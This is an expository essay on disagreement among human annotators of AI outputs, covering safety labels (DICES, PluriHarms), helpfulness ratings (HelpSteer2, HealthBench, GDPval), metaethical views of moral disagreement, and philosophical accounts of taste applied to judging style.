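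Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset creators choose one approach and state which they chose. They reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found two that clearly fitted neither approach. One was the source of the posts they used. The other gave annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, but one of these was the use of a "problematic" hashtag, so annotators had to rely on their own opinions to apply it.

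### Whose opinions

A developer who wants opinions has to decide whose opinions to collect, and collect enough of them. Most projects ask between three and five people. If a population is evenly split about a post, even a random sample of 20 people can easily miss the true share by 20 percentage points. With 100 people, the margin is about 10 points.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. They recruited raters from several ethnic and age groups, and later removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

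The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation. Some were about serious and immediate harm or hatred against a group, and others were about false theories, political controversy or the promotion of brands. If a rater answered yes to any of them, the overall label was "unsafe". A chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose would get the same label as one that praised a brand of trainers. *SimBench* (2025) reprints a similar question from a larger DICES sample, about whether the chatbot's last response is unsafe for any reason, from violence and slurs to conspiracy theories.

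This rule for combining answers also magnifies small mistakes. If a rater had an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering yes to each of the 16 questions, she would label about 28% (1 − 0.98^16) of safe conversations as unsafe. Of the overall labels from the raters that Aroyo and colleagues kept, 33% were "unsafe", so rare mistakes could account for a large share of them.

Google's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label conflicted with the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the guidelines for safety raters, so they are probably right about what the policy on brands forbids. They may also know more about what could cause injury, though their forecasts can be wrong. The raters' answers are better evidence of whether people find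 a joke offensive. The overall label merges all these questions, so the 34% includes mistakes by the raters, possible mistakes by the experts, and cases in which they judged different things.

#### Reasons behind the DICES labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. For each DICES rater, they trained a simple model to predict "unsafe" labels from rules about what a conversation contained, such as a user asking for advice and a chatbot changing the subject. They then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's model but not in a model of the experts' labels.

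Some raters mistakenly flagged conversations because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Others flagged chatbots for changing the subject instead of correcting the user, or for asking follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts counted such responses as safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them. An extra line in the instructions could have clarified how to label them.

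Some differences between raters correlated with demographics. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education labelled the suggestion unsafe, and those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

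The labels don't show whether the groups disagreed about what tea does to a person with a cough or about whether chatbots should give medical advice at all. In the first case, at least one group was wrong. In the second, the standard might be the company's policy or each group's own opinion. Each example is also a single conversation, which the researchers found by comparing many rules. In tests on AI annotators, rules of this kind correctly predicted 71% to 83% of labels, so they only approximate an annotator's reasoning. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that belonging to a group causes people to hold particular views about safety.

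*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) also found that younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. Ethnicity mattered only in combination with factors such as gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A developer who balanced a panel by ethnicity but not by gender could miss these differences.

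#### Borderline requests

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for cases that people would disagree about. They started with 5,692 prompts from an AI safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to plainly harmful. An algorithm then chose 150 of the 62,612 versions. About two-thirds came from the middle of the scale, and the selection covered many kinds of harm and many values.

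One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, using their own values. The researchers gave them a question about today's weather in Seattle as an example of 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders as an example of 100. Ratings rose with the intended level of harm, with a correlation of 0.59. The raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper parts of the scale.

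The annotators rated requests rather than replies, so they had to imagine what might follow. A question about dangerous doses could come from a worried parent, a novelist or someone planning a murder. Two annotators who agree about what would be harmful in each case might still give different ratings because they imagine different people asking.

The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. People tended to give higher ratings to prompts involving direct dangers, such as crime or harm to children, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues also allowed for combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give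 lower ones. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limits how much traits can explain, because the prompts vary so much.

When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. The improvement suggests that annotators differ in lasting ways, because random earlier answers would not help predict later ones. But part of it may come from how people use the scale, since someone who rates everything high is easier to predict once the model has seen a few of her ratings. Some annotators were also so inconsistent that when Ghafouri and colleagues removed them, many of the majority's verdicts changed.

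#### Harm to me and harm to others

Two studies of AI-generated images asked annotators about both their own reactions and other people's. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful or offensive they personally found an image, from 0 to 4. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.2 and white raters 0.77. If the raters reported their own reactions sincerely, these differences are not errors.

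In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators gave lower scores for harm to themselves than for harm to others. Their agreement score was also higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to themselves (0.568).

Higher agreement about harm to others wouldn't make the annotators' answers correct. If "others" meant people like the annotators, their answers would be too high on average, since they reported less harm to themselves. But they may have had different people in mind, such as children or members of a group the image mocks. A developer could test this by naming the group in the question and then asking its members directly.

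### Whether moral questions have correct answers

Suppose the company in the paracetamol example starts letting its chatbot discuss doses. Everyone accepts that the chatbot's occasional errors will injure ten people a year, and that its correct answers will prevent fifty injuries among people who would otherwise have guessed. Ann thinks the company is wrong to allow this, because it knowingly gives dangerous advice to some people who trust it. Ben thinks refusing would be wrong, because more people would be hurt. They agree on the forecast, so better medical information won't settle their disagreement.

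Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, if Ann and Ben's question has a definite answer, at least one of them is mistaken, and a developer can treat the disagreement as error. If the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem held, a majority vote could then be evidence of the right answer. These assumptions are hard to check because there is no uncontroversial answer key for testing annotators' moral judgement. Annotators who grew up in the same society may also have the same blind spots.

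According to relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to a framework, such as the moral code of a society. If Ann and Ben have different frameworks, both can be right. Either could still make a mistake within their own framework, for example by overlooking what its principles imply. The moral question then resembles a question about people, but a survey might not answer it, because most members of a society could fail to notice that a rule they all accept forbids something they do.

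Expressivists think that when Ann calls the policy wrong, she is mainly expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, or a commitment about how to act, rather than describing a fact. On this view, Ann and Ben disagree somewhat as two people do when one wants to eat out and the other wants to stay home. Their disagreement differs from liking different necklaces, because each person can wear the necklace she likes, but the company can't both allow and forbid the same replies.

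Many expressivists still want to call some moral views mistaken. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, argues that they can, because calling a view mistaken may itself express a commitment, for instance to the idea that better-informed and more careful thinking would improve that view. So relativists and expressivists can both find errors in moral judgements, but unlike realists, they can't infer an error from disagreement alone. They also can't treat a vote as evidence of a moral truth independent of everyone's attitudes and frameworks.

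Disagreement between annotators doesn't show which of these views is right. In *Ethics* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by imperfect perception of objective values. Realists reply that people also disagreed for centuries about the age of the Earth, even though it had a definite age, and that many moral disputes rest on factual ones, such as how many people a policy will injure. Mackie's supporters can answer that scientists eventually found ways to measure the Earth's age, and that no comparable method exists for a case like Ann and Ben's, where both accept the same facts.

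Agreement doesn't decide the matter either. Nearly everyone thinks a chatbot should not help someone traffic children, and realists, relativists and expressivists would all expect a very high agreement rate on this. A realist can say that people recognise a moral truth, a relativist that the moral codes of nearly all societies forbid such help, and an expressivist that nearly everyone cares about children and disapproves of hurting them.

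What people agreed on in the past poses a problem for some of these views. Many societies once widely accepted slavery. Realists can say that the majority was wrong, and expressivists can condemn slavery whatever people felt about it at the time. Relativists have more difficulty if a society's own code permitted slavery, although they can reply that it violated other principles in the code, such as a duty not to be cruel. Philosophers who use this example against relativism rely on the conviction that slavery was wrong even where people approved of it, and a relativist may not accept that this conviction is universally true.

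Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The answer doesn't depend on which side has more supporters, though the opinions of people who have studied the arguments may be some evidence.

The company can get consistent labels without waiting for an answer. If it writes a rule that the chatbot may give only the dose on the packet, Ann and Ben can apply it and label nearly every reply the same way. Ann can apply the rule correctly while still believing that the company should not allow any doses.

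## Helpfulness

A reply is helpful if it serves the user's purpose in asking. Whether it does is a fact about that user, so "Is this reply helpful?" can have a correct answer, as long as it is clear who the user is and what they wanted. But the annotator is usually someone else, who has to guess the purpose from a short prompt.

### Whose purpose

Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example of a user prompt. A nurse worn out by night shifts might want ways to change her hours, while a lawyer bored after ten years might want a new specialty. If Ann imagines the lawyer and Ben imagines the nurse, they may pick different replies, and each may be right about the person they imagined. But only one person sent the prompt, so when they disagree, at most one of them has picked the reply that helps that person more.

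Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They acknowledge that annotators could misread a user's intent because they hadn't written the prompts themselves. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and such requests often leave a lot to guess. Anthropic's crowdworkers had an advantage here because they judged replies to their own messages.

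The annotators of *HelpSteer2* were even further from the user. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a website where people share their conversations with ChatGPT, and the team kept only the users' messages. About 29% of the samples had several turns, and for these another AI model wrote new versions of the earlier replies. Annotators therefore read conversations that no user had had, in which the user's last message may have been a reaction to a reply that had been replaced.

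Helpfulness depends on two separate facts, what the user wants and whether the reply achieves it. Users are the authority on the first but can be wrong about the second. Someone who wants to clear up a rash, for example, may be delighted with a reply that recommends a useless supplement. A user's thumbs-up is therefore good evidence of whether the reply addressed what they wanted, but weaker evidence of whether the advice works.

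Some users don't yet know what they want. The person asking about their career might realize only after reading five ideas that they want shorter hours. Until they have formed a purpose, there may be no fact about which of two sensible lists is more helpful, though a list unrelated to careers would still be wrong.

### The parts of a helpful reply

The guidelines for *HelpSteer2* annotators include the request "Create a list of things to prevent and treat eczema", followed by an instruction to start each item with a plus sign. One sample reply has 20 items. It begins with everyday advice such as avoiding harsh soaps, continues with creams, supplements and light therapy, and breaks off in the middle of a word with "Try mirtaz". To judge whether a list like this is helpful, an annotator has to answer at least four questions:

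| Part of helpfulness | Question about the list | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys explicit constraints | Does every item start with a plus sign? | Set rule, which the user wrote |
| Is correct | Do the treatments work? | Independent fact |
| Is complete | Does the list cover what this user needs? | Fact about the user |
| Suits the reader | Can this user understand the list and act on it? | Fact about the user |

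**Constraints.** A person or a program can check for plus signs. Ouyang and colleagues had a separate flag for whether an output satisfied constraints like this, such as a two-paragraph limit. But it isn't always clear what counts as a constraint. In another example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No?" The guidelines give the reply "No" the full 4 points for helpfulness, but give only 3 to a sentence saying there are no religious comments. This treats "Yes or No?" as a rule about wording. A user who only wanted the information might find both replies equally helpful.

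**Correctness.** The eczema list suggests borage oil or evening primrose oil supplements. A 2013 Cochrane review of clinical trials found that neither relieved eczema better than a placebo. The guidelines nevertheless give the list 3 out of 4 for correctness, a score they reserve for replies with no misleading information. The score may be an oversight, or the guidelines may not count a suggestion to try something as a claim that it works.

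**Completeness.** The list also includes hydrocortisone cream, and American packets tell people to ask a doctor before using it on a child under two. The parent of a baby with eczema needs that warning, but an adult with eczema doesn't. The unfinished last item probably refers to mirtazapine, an antidepressant that doctors sometimes prescribe for itching, and few people looking for household tips would mind its absence. A developer could instead ask whether the list includes every treatment in a national medical guideline. That rule doesn't depend on the user, so it is easier to check but may not match what the user needs.

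**Suitability.** Under the guidelines, the list's language is expert level, the most complex of five levels. That language would suit a dermatologist, but a parent may not know what phototherapy is.

An overall rating has to combine all four parts, and how much each one matters also depends on the user's purpose. A user who can't sleep because of itching probably doesn't care whether list items are marked with plus signs. But if a user plans to feed the list into software that recognizes items by their plus signs, a list without them may be useless.

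### Agreement in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2's annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4 on five attributes. One of these, correctness, also covered completeness. The team published weighted kappa for each attribute at three stages of the project:

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After dropping disputed samples | Rise in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | +0.085 |
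| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | +0.012 |

Some of the first increase may reflect better understanding, because the team clarified difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the request is unclear. But at the same stage, the team also kept only the three annotations that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. It then dropped the samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. By the end, it had excluded about half of all annotations.

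Suppose five annotators give a reply 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4 for helpfulness. Keeping only the three scores that agree most, 3, 4 and 4, raises the average from 2.4 to 3.7 and lowers the average squared gap between two annotators from 6.6 to 0.7. The two low scores disappear from both the data and the agreement figure. The annotators who gave them may have misread the reply, noticed a serious flaw or imagined a different user.

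The team acknowledges that annotators can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" as well as misunderstandings. Removing disputed samples may still make sense for training a reward model. But the 0.791 measures agreement only among the annotations left after filtering, so it overstates how well people agree about helpfulness in general.

Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in the same project. They kept all the annotations and found a kappa of 0.389. Filtering may not account for the whole gap between 0.389 and 0.791. They don't specify whether they compared annotators' scores or the preferences derived from those scores, and the preferences would probably show less agreement.

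The last step only removed samples, so the last column of the table shows the effect of filtering more clearly. The team used helpfulness scores to choose which samples to remove, and kappa for helpfulness rose by 0.085. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, and its kappa rose by 0.078. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), and its kappa rose by only 0.012.

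The correlation of 0.94 could mean that a false or incomplete reply rarely serves a user's purpose. It could also mean that annotators who couldn't ask the user anything relied on what they could check.

The table also seems to show that annotators agreed much better about helpfulness than about coherence, but this is partly because almost every reply was coherent. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so even two unrelated ratings would usually have been close. If two annotators' scores have the same average and the same standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread, then

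weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators) / (2 × SD²)

Helpfulness scores had an SD of 1.27 and a kappa of 0.791. The average squared gap between two annotators' scores is therefore (1 − 0.791) × 2 × 1.27², or 0.67, so the typical gap is about 0.8 points. Coherence scores had an SD of 0.65, and the same calculation gives about 0.7 points. Annotators therefore differed by about as many points on helpfulness as on coherence, although the two kappas are very different. The calculation is rough because the published SDs may describe scores averaged over several annotators, but correcting for that would bring the two gaps closer.

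### Written criteria

Replacing one broad question with many narrow ones can make helpfulness easier to check. OpenAI did this in HealthBench, a test of how well AI systems handle health conversations. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), physicians wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations, such as facts a reply should include or technical jargon it should avoid. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* gives the totals as 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria.

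Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. An AI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

The physicians agreed with each other only moderately. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. The paper also analyses 60,896 published judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and since nearly every case had exactly two physicians, two physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time.

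Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement was 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. This puts kappa at roughly 0.36, about the same as when Lv and colleagues' experts chose between reports on daily life. So breaking helpfulness into yes/no criteria didn't guarantee high agreement, even among specialists.

Missing information about the user seems to explain some of these splits. In a separate process, physicians had classified part of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

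| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

One would expect this if helpfulness depends on the user's situation and purpose. If a message mentions chest pain without giving the patient's age or how long the pain has lasted, two physicians may assume different details and disagree about whether the reply gives suitable advice. When the medical question has no settled answer, they may still agree that a good reply should say so.

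But the kind of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness explained little too, since the choice of physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't establish what caused it. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of it may come from judgments that the same physician wouldn't repeat. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time when the biopsy showed atypia, a borderline abnormality.

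### Choosing and weighting the criteria

An obvious objection is that written criteria don't remove the judgement about what is helpful, but move it to the people who choose and weight the criteria. Suppose a physician writes four criteria for the eczema request, and two replies meet different ones:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends moisturizing every day | +8 | Met | Met |
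| Explains when to see a doctor | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids technical terms | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends an ineffective supplement | −5 | Met | Not met |

The maximum is 18 points. Reply A earns 9, or 50%, and Reply B earns 12, or 67%. If the physician makes the advice about seeing a doctor worth 10 points instead of 6, the maximum becomes 22 and Reply A scores higher, 59% to 55%. Two annotators who agreed on every criterion before this change would still agree after it.

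Defenders of written criteria can reply that such criteria make the judgement easier to examine. An annotator's preference for Reply B doesn't show how much she cared about the missing advice. If the criteria give that advice a weight of 6 points, a colleague can argue that this is too low. The same weight also applies to every reply to that request, regardless of the annotator's mood.

The weights may also have a standard they can be checked against. If they are supposed to reflect what people with eczema need, a developer can test them by finding out which replies helped those people. If they are supposed to reflect OpenAI's priorities, they are a rule that OpenAI sets. The objection is right that the judgement moves into the weights, but it doesn't show that the judgement has no correct answer.

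Criteria can also leave some judgement to the annotators. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria behind the physicians' judgements as factual, procedural or normative, and by majority vote about 70% were normative. A normative criterion requires a value judgement, such as whether an explanation is clear enough. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more normative wording, but the effect was small. The classification is uncertain, because one model classified 91% of the criteria as normative and another 71%.

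### Comparing finished work

Another approach is to give experts a detailed request and enough time to judge the results as a whole. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on a professional's actual work, such as a legal document or a slide presentation. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI-written work with a human expert's. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabeled results, then ranked the results and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

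These annotators had to guess less about the user's purpose than most annotators do. Experts rated 89% of the 220 requests as well specified. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 performed worse on the shortened requests because it had trouble inferring the missing context.

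Even so, the experts' agreement was only 70.8%, slightly below the 72.6% among InstructGPT's training annotators. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each judgement a score H of 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For each pair of experts,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one judgment is a tie and the other is a win, they therefore count as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random among the three options would agree about 56% of the time by this measure, compared with 50% if there were only two options. Agreement between experts was highest for the least capable models, whose work rarely won and was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

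Expertise and time may still help, even though the figure is similar to InstructGPT's, because the experts were judging much longer and more complicated work. They considered style, formatting and appearance as well as accuracy, so the comparison wasn't purely factual even with a detailed request. The experts had the right occupation, but they weren't the client or manager who would use the work. Two lawyers might disagree about whether a memo should include every argument or be short enough for a busy client to finish.

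The researchers also had other experts re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. About 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5, while about 29% called its work bad or worse. The rest, nearly half, called it acceptable but not as good as the human's. In those cases, GPT-5's work was also good enough to use, which the comparison alone doesn't show.

### Several acceptable replies

To test how often more than one reply is acceptable, Chua and colleagues let people approve as many replies as they liked. They based their prompts on online discussions in Malaysia about subjects such as religion, work and the use of the Malay language in private companies. Three AI models each wrote a reply to every prompt, and three participants independently marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts.

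On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three replies were acceptable to a majority. Only 21 prompts had exactly one such reply, and one had none. If participants had been forced to choose one reply, every prompt would have had a winner, and a developer might have inferred that the other replies were wrong.

On 44 of the 107 prompts, at least two replies tied for the most approvals, so picking a winner would often have been arbitrary. When Chua and colleagues assigned one winner to each prompt anyway, the reply labelled A won 57 times and B won 36 times, although B had received more approvals overall (220 to 212). The rule for breaking ties may account for A's lead.

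The 79% is weaker evidence of agreement about particular replies. Participants approved 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. Suppose each participant had approved replies at random at that rate. A given reply would win majority approval with probability

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

and at least two of the three replies would do so with probability

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

So random approvals would have produced about the same result. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they weren't approving at random. On the prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three accepted practical workplace advice. Two also accepted a reply that explained the tension between the national language and business habits.

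The instructions stated that there was no single correct answer and that participants could accept any number of replies, which probably encouraged them to approve several. The prompts were also about topics on which Malaysians were likely to disagree, so the share might be lower for requests about spreadsheets or eczema.

Two acceptable replies may not be equally helpful. Someone with eczema might be satisfied with either of two lists of treatments, but the treatments on one list might clear up the rash in a week and those on the other in a month. A developer who wants to know whether a reply is good enough and whether it is the best available has to ask annotators each question separately.

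## Tone and style

A developer may ask annotators whether a reply is too long, which of two poems is better, or whether a draft is formal enough for a court filing. Some of these questions may have a correct answer, although questions about tone and style seem the least likely of all to have one. Courts have conventions about how filings should read, and the philosopher David Hume argued that some people are better judges than others, even of poems. Coyne would leave many questions about tone and style to the system's designers.

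### Disagreement in which nobody errs

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity believes he isn't, though both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully. Kölbel thinks most people accept that this can happen in matters of taste. Two people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that one of them has made a mistake, as they would if they disagreed about how many people are in a room.

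However, a short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible:

1. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
2. If Matisse isn't better, Olivia believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

Philosophers respond to this argument in different ways, which affect what a vote between two poems could mean:

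| View | When two annotators disagree about a poem | What a majority vote can show |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | One is wrong, though perhaps nobody can find out which | Which poem is better, if annotators are right more often than not |
| Indexical relativism | Each is talking about her own preference, so they don't contradict each other | Which poem more annotators prefer |
| Kölbel's relativism | They contradict each other, but each can be right from her own perspective | Which poem more annotators prefer |

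Kölbel objects that, under realism, if Olivia and Felicity disagree even though both know everything relevant and reason without error, a flawless method must have led one of them to a false belief. Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, names Kölbel and Peter Lasersohn as prominent defenders of faultless disagreement. Lasersohn made the truth of claims about taste relative to a judge, so "Roller coasters are fun" can be true for one person and false for another. Schafer (2011), however, argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that realists can accept the kind of faultless disagreement people have about taste.

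Kölbel doesn't claim that every disagreement about taste is faultless. If Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, a photograph could correct him. An annotator who prefers one poem because she skimmed the other is making a similar mistake.

### Hume's practised judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume starts with the sceptic's case. An opinion about a fact can be wrong because it refers to something beyond itself, but a feeling doesn't, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem can all be right. Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality of objects, but he says people treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in quality. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who claimed that a pond was as large as the ocean.

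Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what makes some judges better than others. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Good critics similarly notice small qualities that other people miss. They also need good sense, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume says the joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste.

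The key in Hume's story shows that the two men tasted something real, but it doesn't show that leather makes wine worse, which Hume also needs. Similarly, a practised reader might find six clichés in a poem, and anyone could then count them, but the count wouldn't show that clichés make the poem worse, because another reader might enjoy familiar phrases.

Hume could reply that many people who overlook a fine line enjoy it once somebody points it out. If Ann changes her mind about the poem after seeing the clichés, she hadn't taken it in properly before. If she sees them and still likes the poem, her taste may just be different. Hume also thinks a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard can decide between a taste for concise writing and one for rich, copious writing.

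### Too long, better, formal enough

The question "Is this reply too long?" has a correct answer if the user asked for under 100 words. It may also have one if the user wanted to find a phone number quickly and the reply put it in the sixth paragraph. But whether an annotator enjoys reading 356 words about necklaces depends on temperament, and Hume thought no standard could settle differences of that kind.

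Hume's argument applies better to the question "Is this poem better?", because readers can misunderstand a poem. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) cites a study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which ordinary readers preferred AI-written poems to those of famous poets, including Shakespeare. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the others for incoherence. A reader who marks down a coherent sonnet because she thinks it makes no sense is mistaken, but she may not be if she understands both poems and still prefers the simpler one.

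Whether a text is formal enough for a court filing depends on convention. Some conventions are set rules. In the US federal courts of appeals, for instance, a main brief can normally contain no more than 13,000 words, so a word count can settle whether it is too long. Formality depends more on what judges and lawyers accept, which is a fact about people. A brief that opens with "Hey judge" isn't formal enough, even if annotators who have never seen a brief find it friendly.

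The convention doesn't settle every case. In their 2008 book on persuading judges, the legal-writing expert Bryan Garner recommended using contractions occasionally, while the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia opposed them. Whether a brief with a few contractions is formal enough may therefore have no answer until somebody names the judge. Hume similarly argues that a critic has to judge a speech from the position of its audience, because an orator addresses a particular audience.

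A developer may find it hard to put a stylistic convention into words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one language model labeled texts for a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and a second model tried to reconstruct the instruction from the labels. Across about 1,200 concepts, those based on a local pattern, like the surprise ending, were the easiest to convey. Others, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain difficult even for much larger models. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. Annotators may therefore agree about style even when nobody has managed to write down the rule.

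### Whether experts converge

If Hume is right, practised readers should agree with each other more than other readers do. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the human passages with the AI ones. Nobody was told which passages came from an AI model.

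Readers chose the better-written passage in some comparisons. In others, they saw an original passage by the author and chose the closer imitation. At first, the AI models had only instructions and sample passages to work from. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Kappa was:

| Question | AI model | MFA writers | General readers |
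|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Instructions only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Instructions only | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The MFA writers agreed more in every row, as Hume would predict, but practice may not be the only reason. They earned $75 for every ten comparisons of writing quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the writers may have read more carefully. They had also studied in similar programmes and may have learned the same tastes there. A shared education can create the kind of prejudice that Hume wants critics to be free of.

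The more confidently a detection program classified a passage as AI-written, the less the MFA writers liked it when the models had been given only instructions. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever the program detected. These results confirm that some of what the MFA writers noticed was a real feature of the text, but they don't show that the feature makes the writing worse.

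The two groups also preferred different passages. The published odds ratios imply that when the model had only instructions, MFA writers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, compared with 57% for general readers. A developer would therefore tend to record a different winner depending on which group voted. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, MFA writers 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

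*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal among 28 MFA writers. In interviews afterwards, the writers said that preferring AI passages had shaken their confidence in their own taste. Hume argued that a critic should consider only the work itself, and on that view learning who wrote a passage is no reason to think it worse. But the writers may have had another reason to doubt their taste, if they had believed they could recognise a quality in human writing that AI writing lacked.

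Marco and colleagues looked for differences between kinds of reader in five existing datasets covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories. They trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the stories, then grouped readers by which features mattered most. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. Marco and colleagues conclude that what counts as good writing depends on the reader. However, the experts and non-experts came from different datasets and had read different stories, so the texts may explain some of the difference. A follower of Hume could also say that the non-experts overlooked the themes.

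#### When the stories are close in quality

Agreement also depends on how much the works differ in quality. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, using written definitions of psychological depth that covered qualities such as authenticity and empathy. They agreed 53.8% of the time, barely more than chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07. Earlier readers used the same definitions on stories that differed more in quality, and their alpha was about 0.72.

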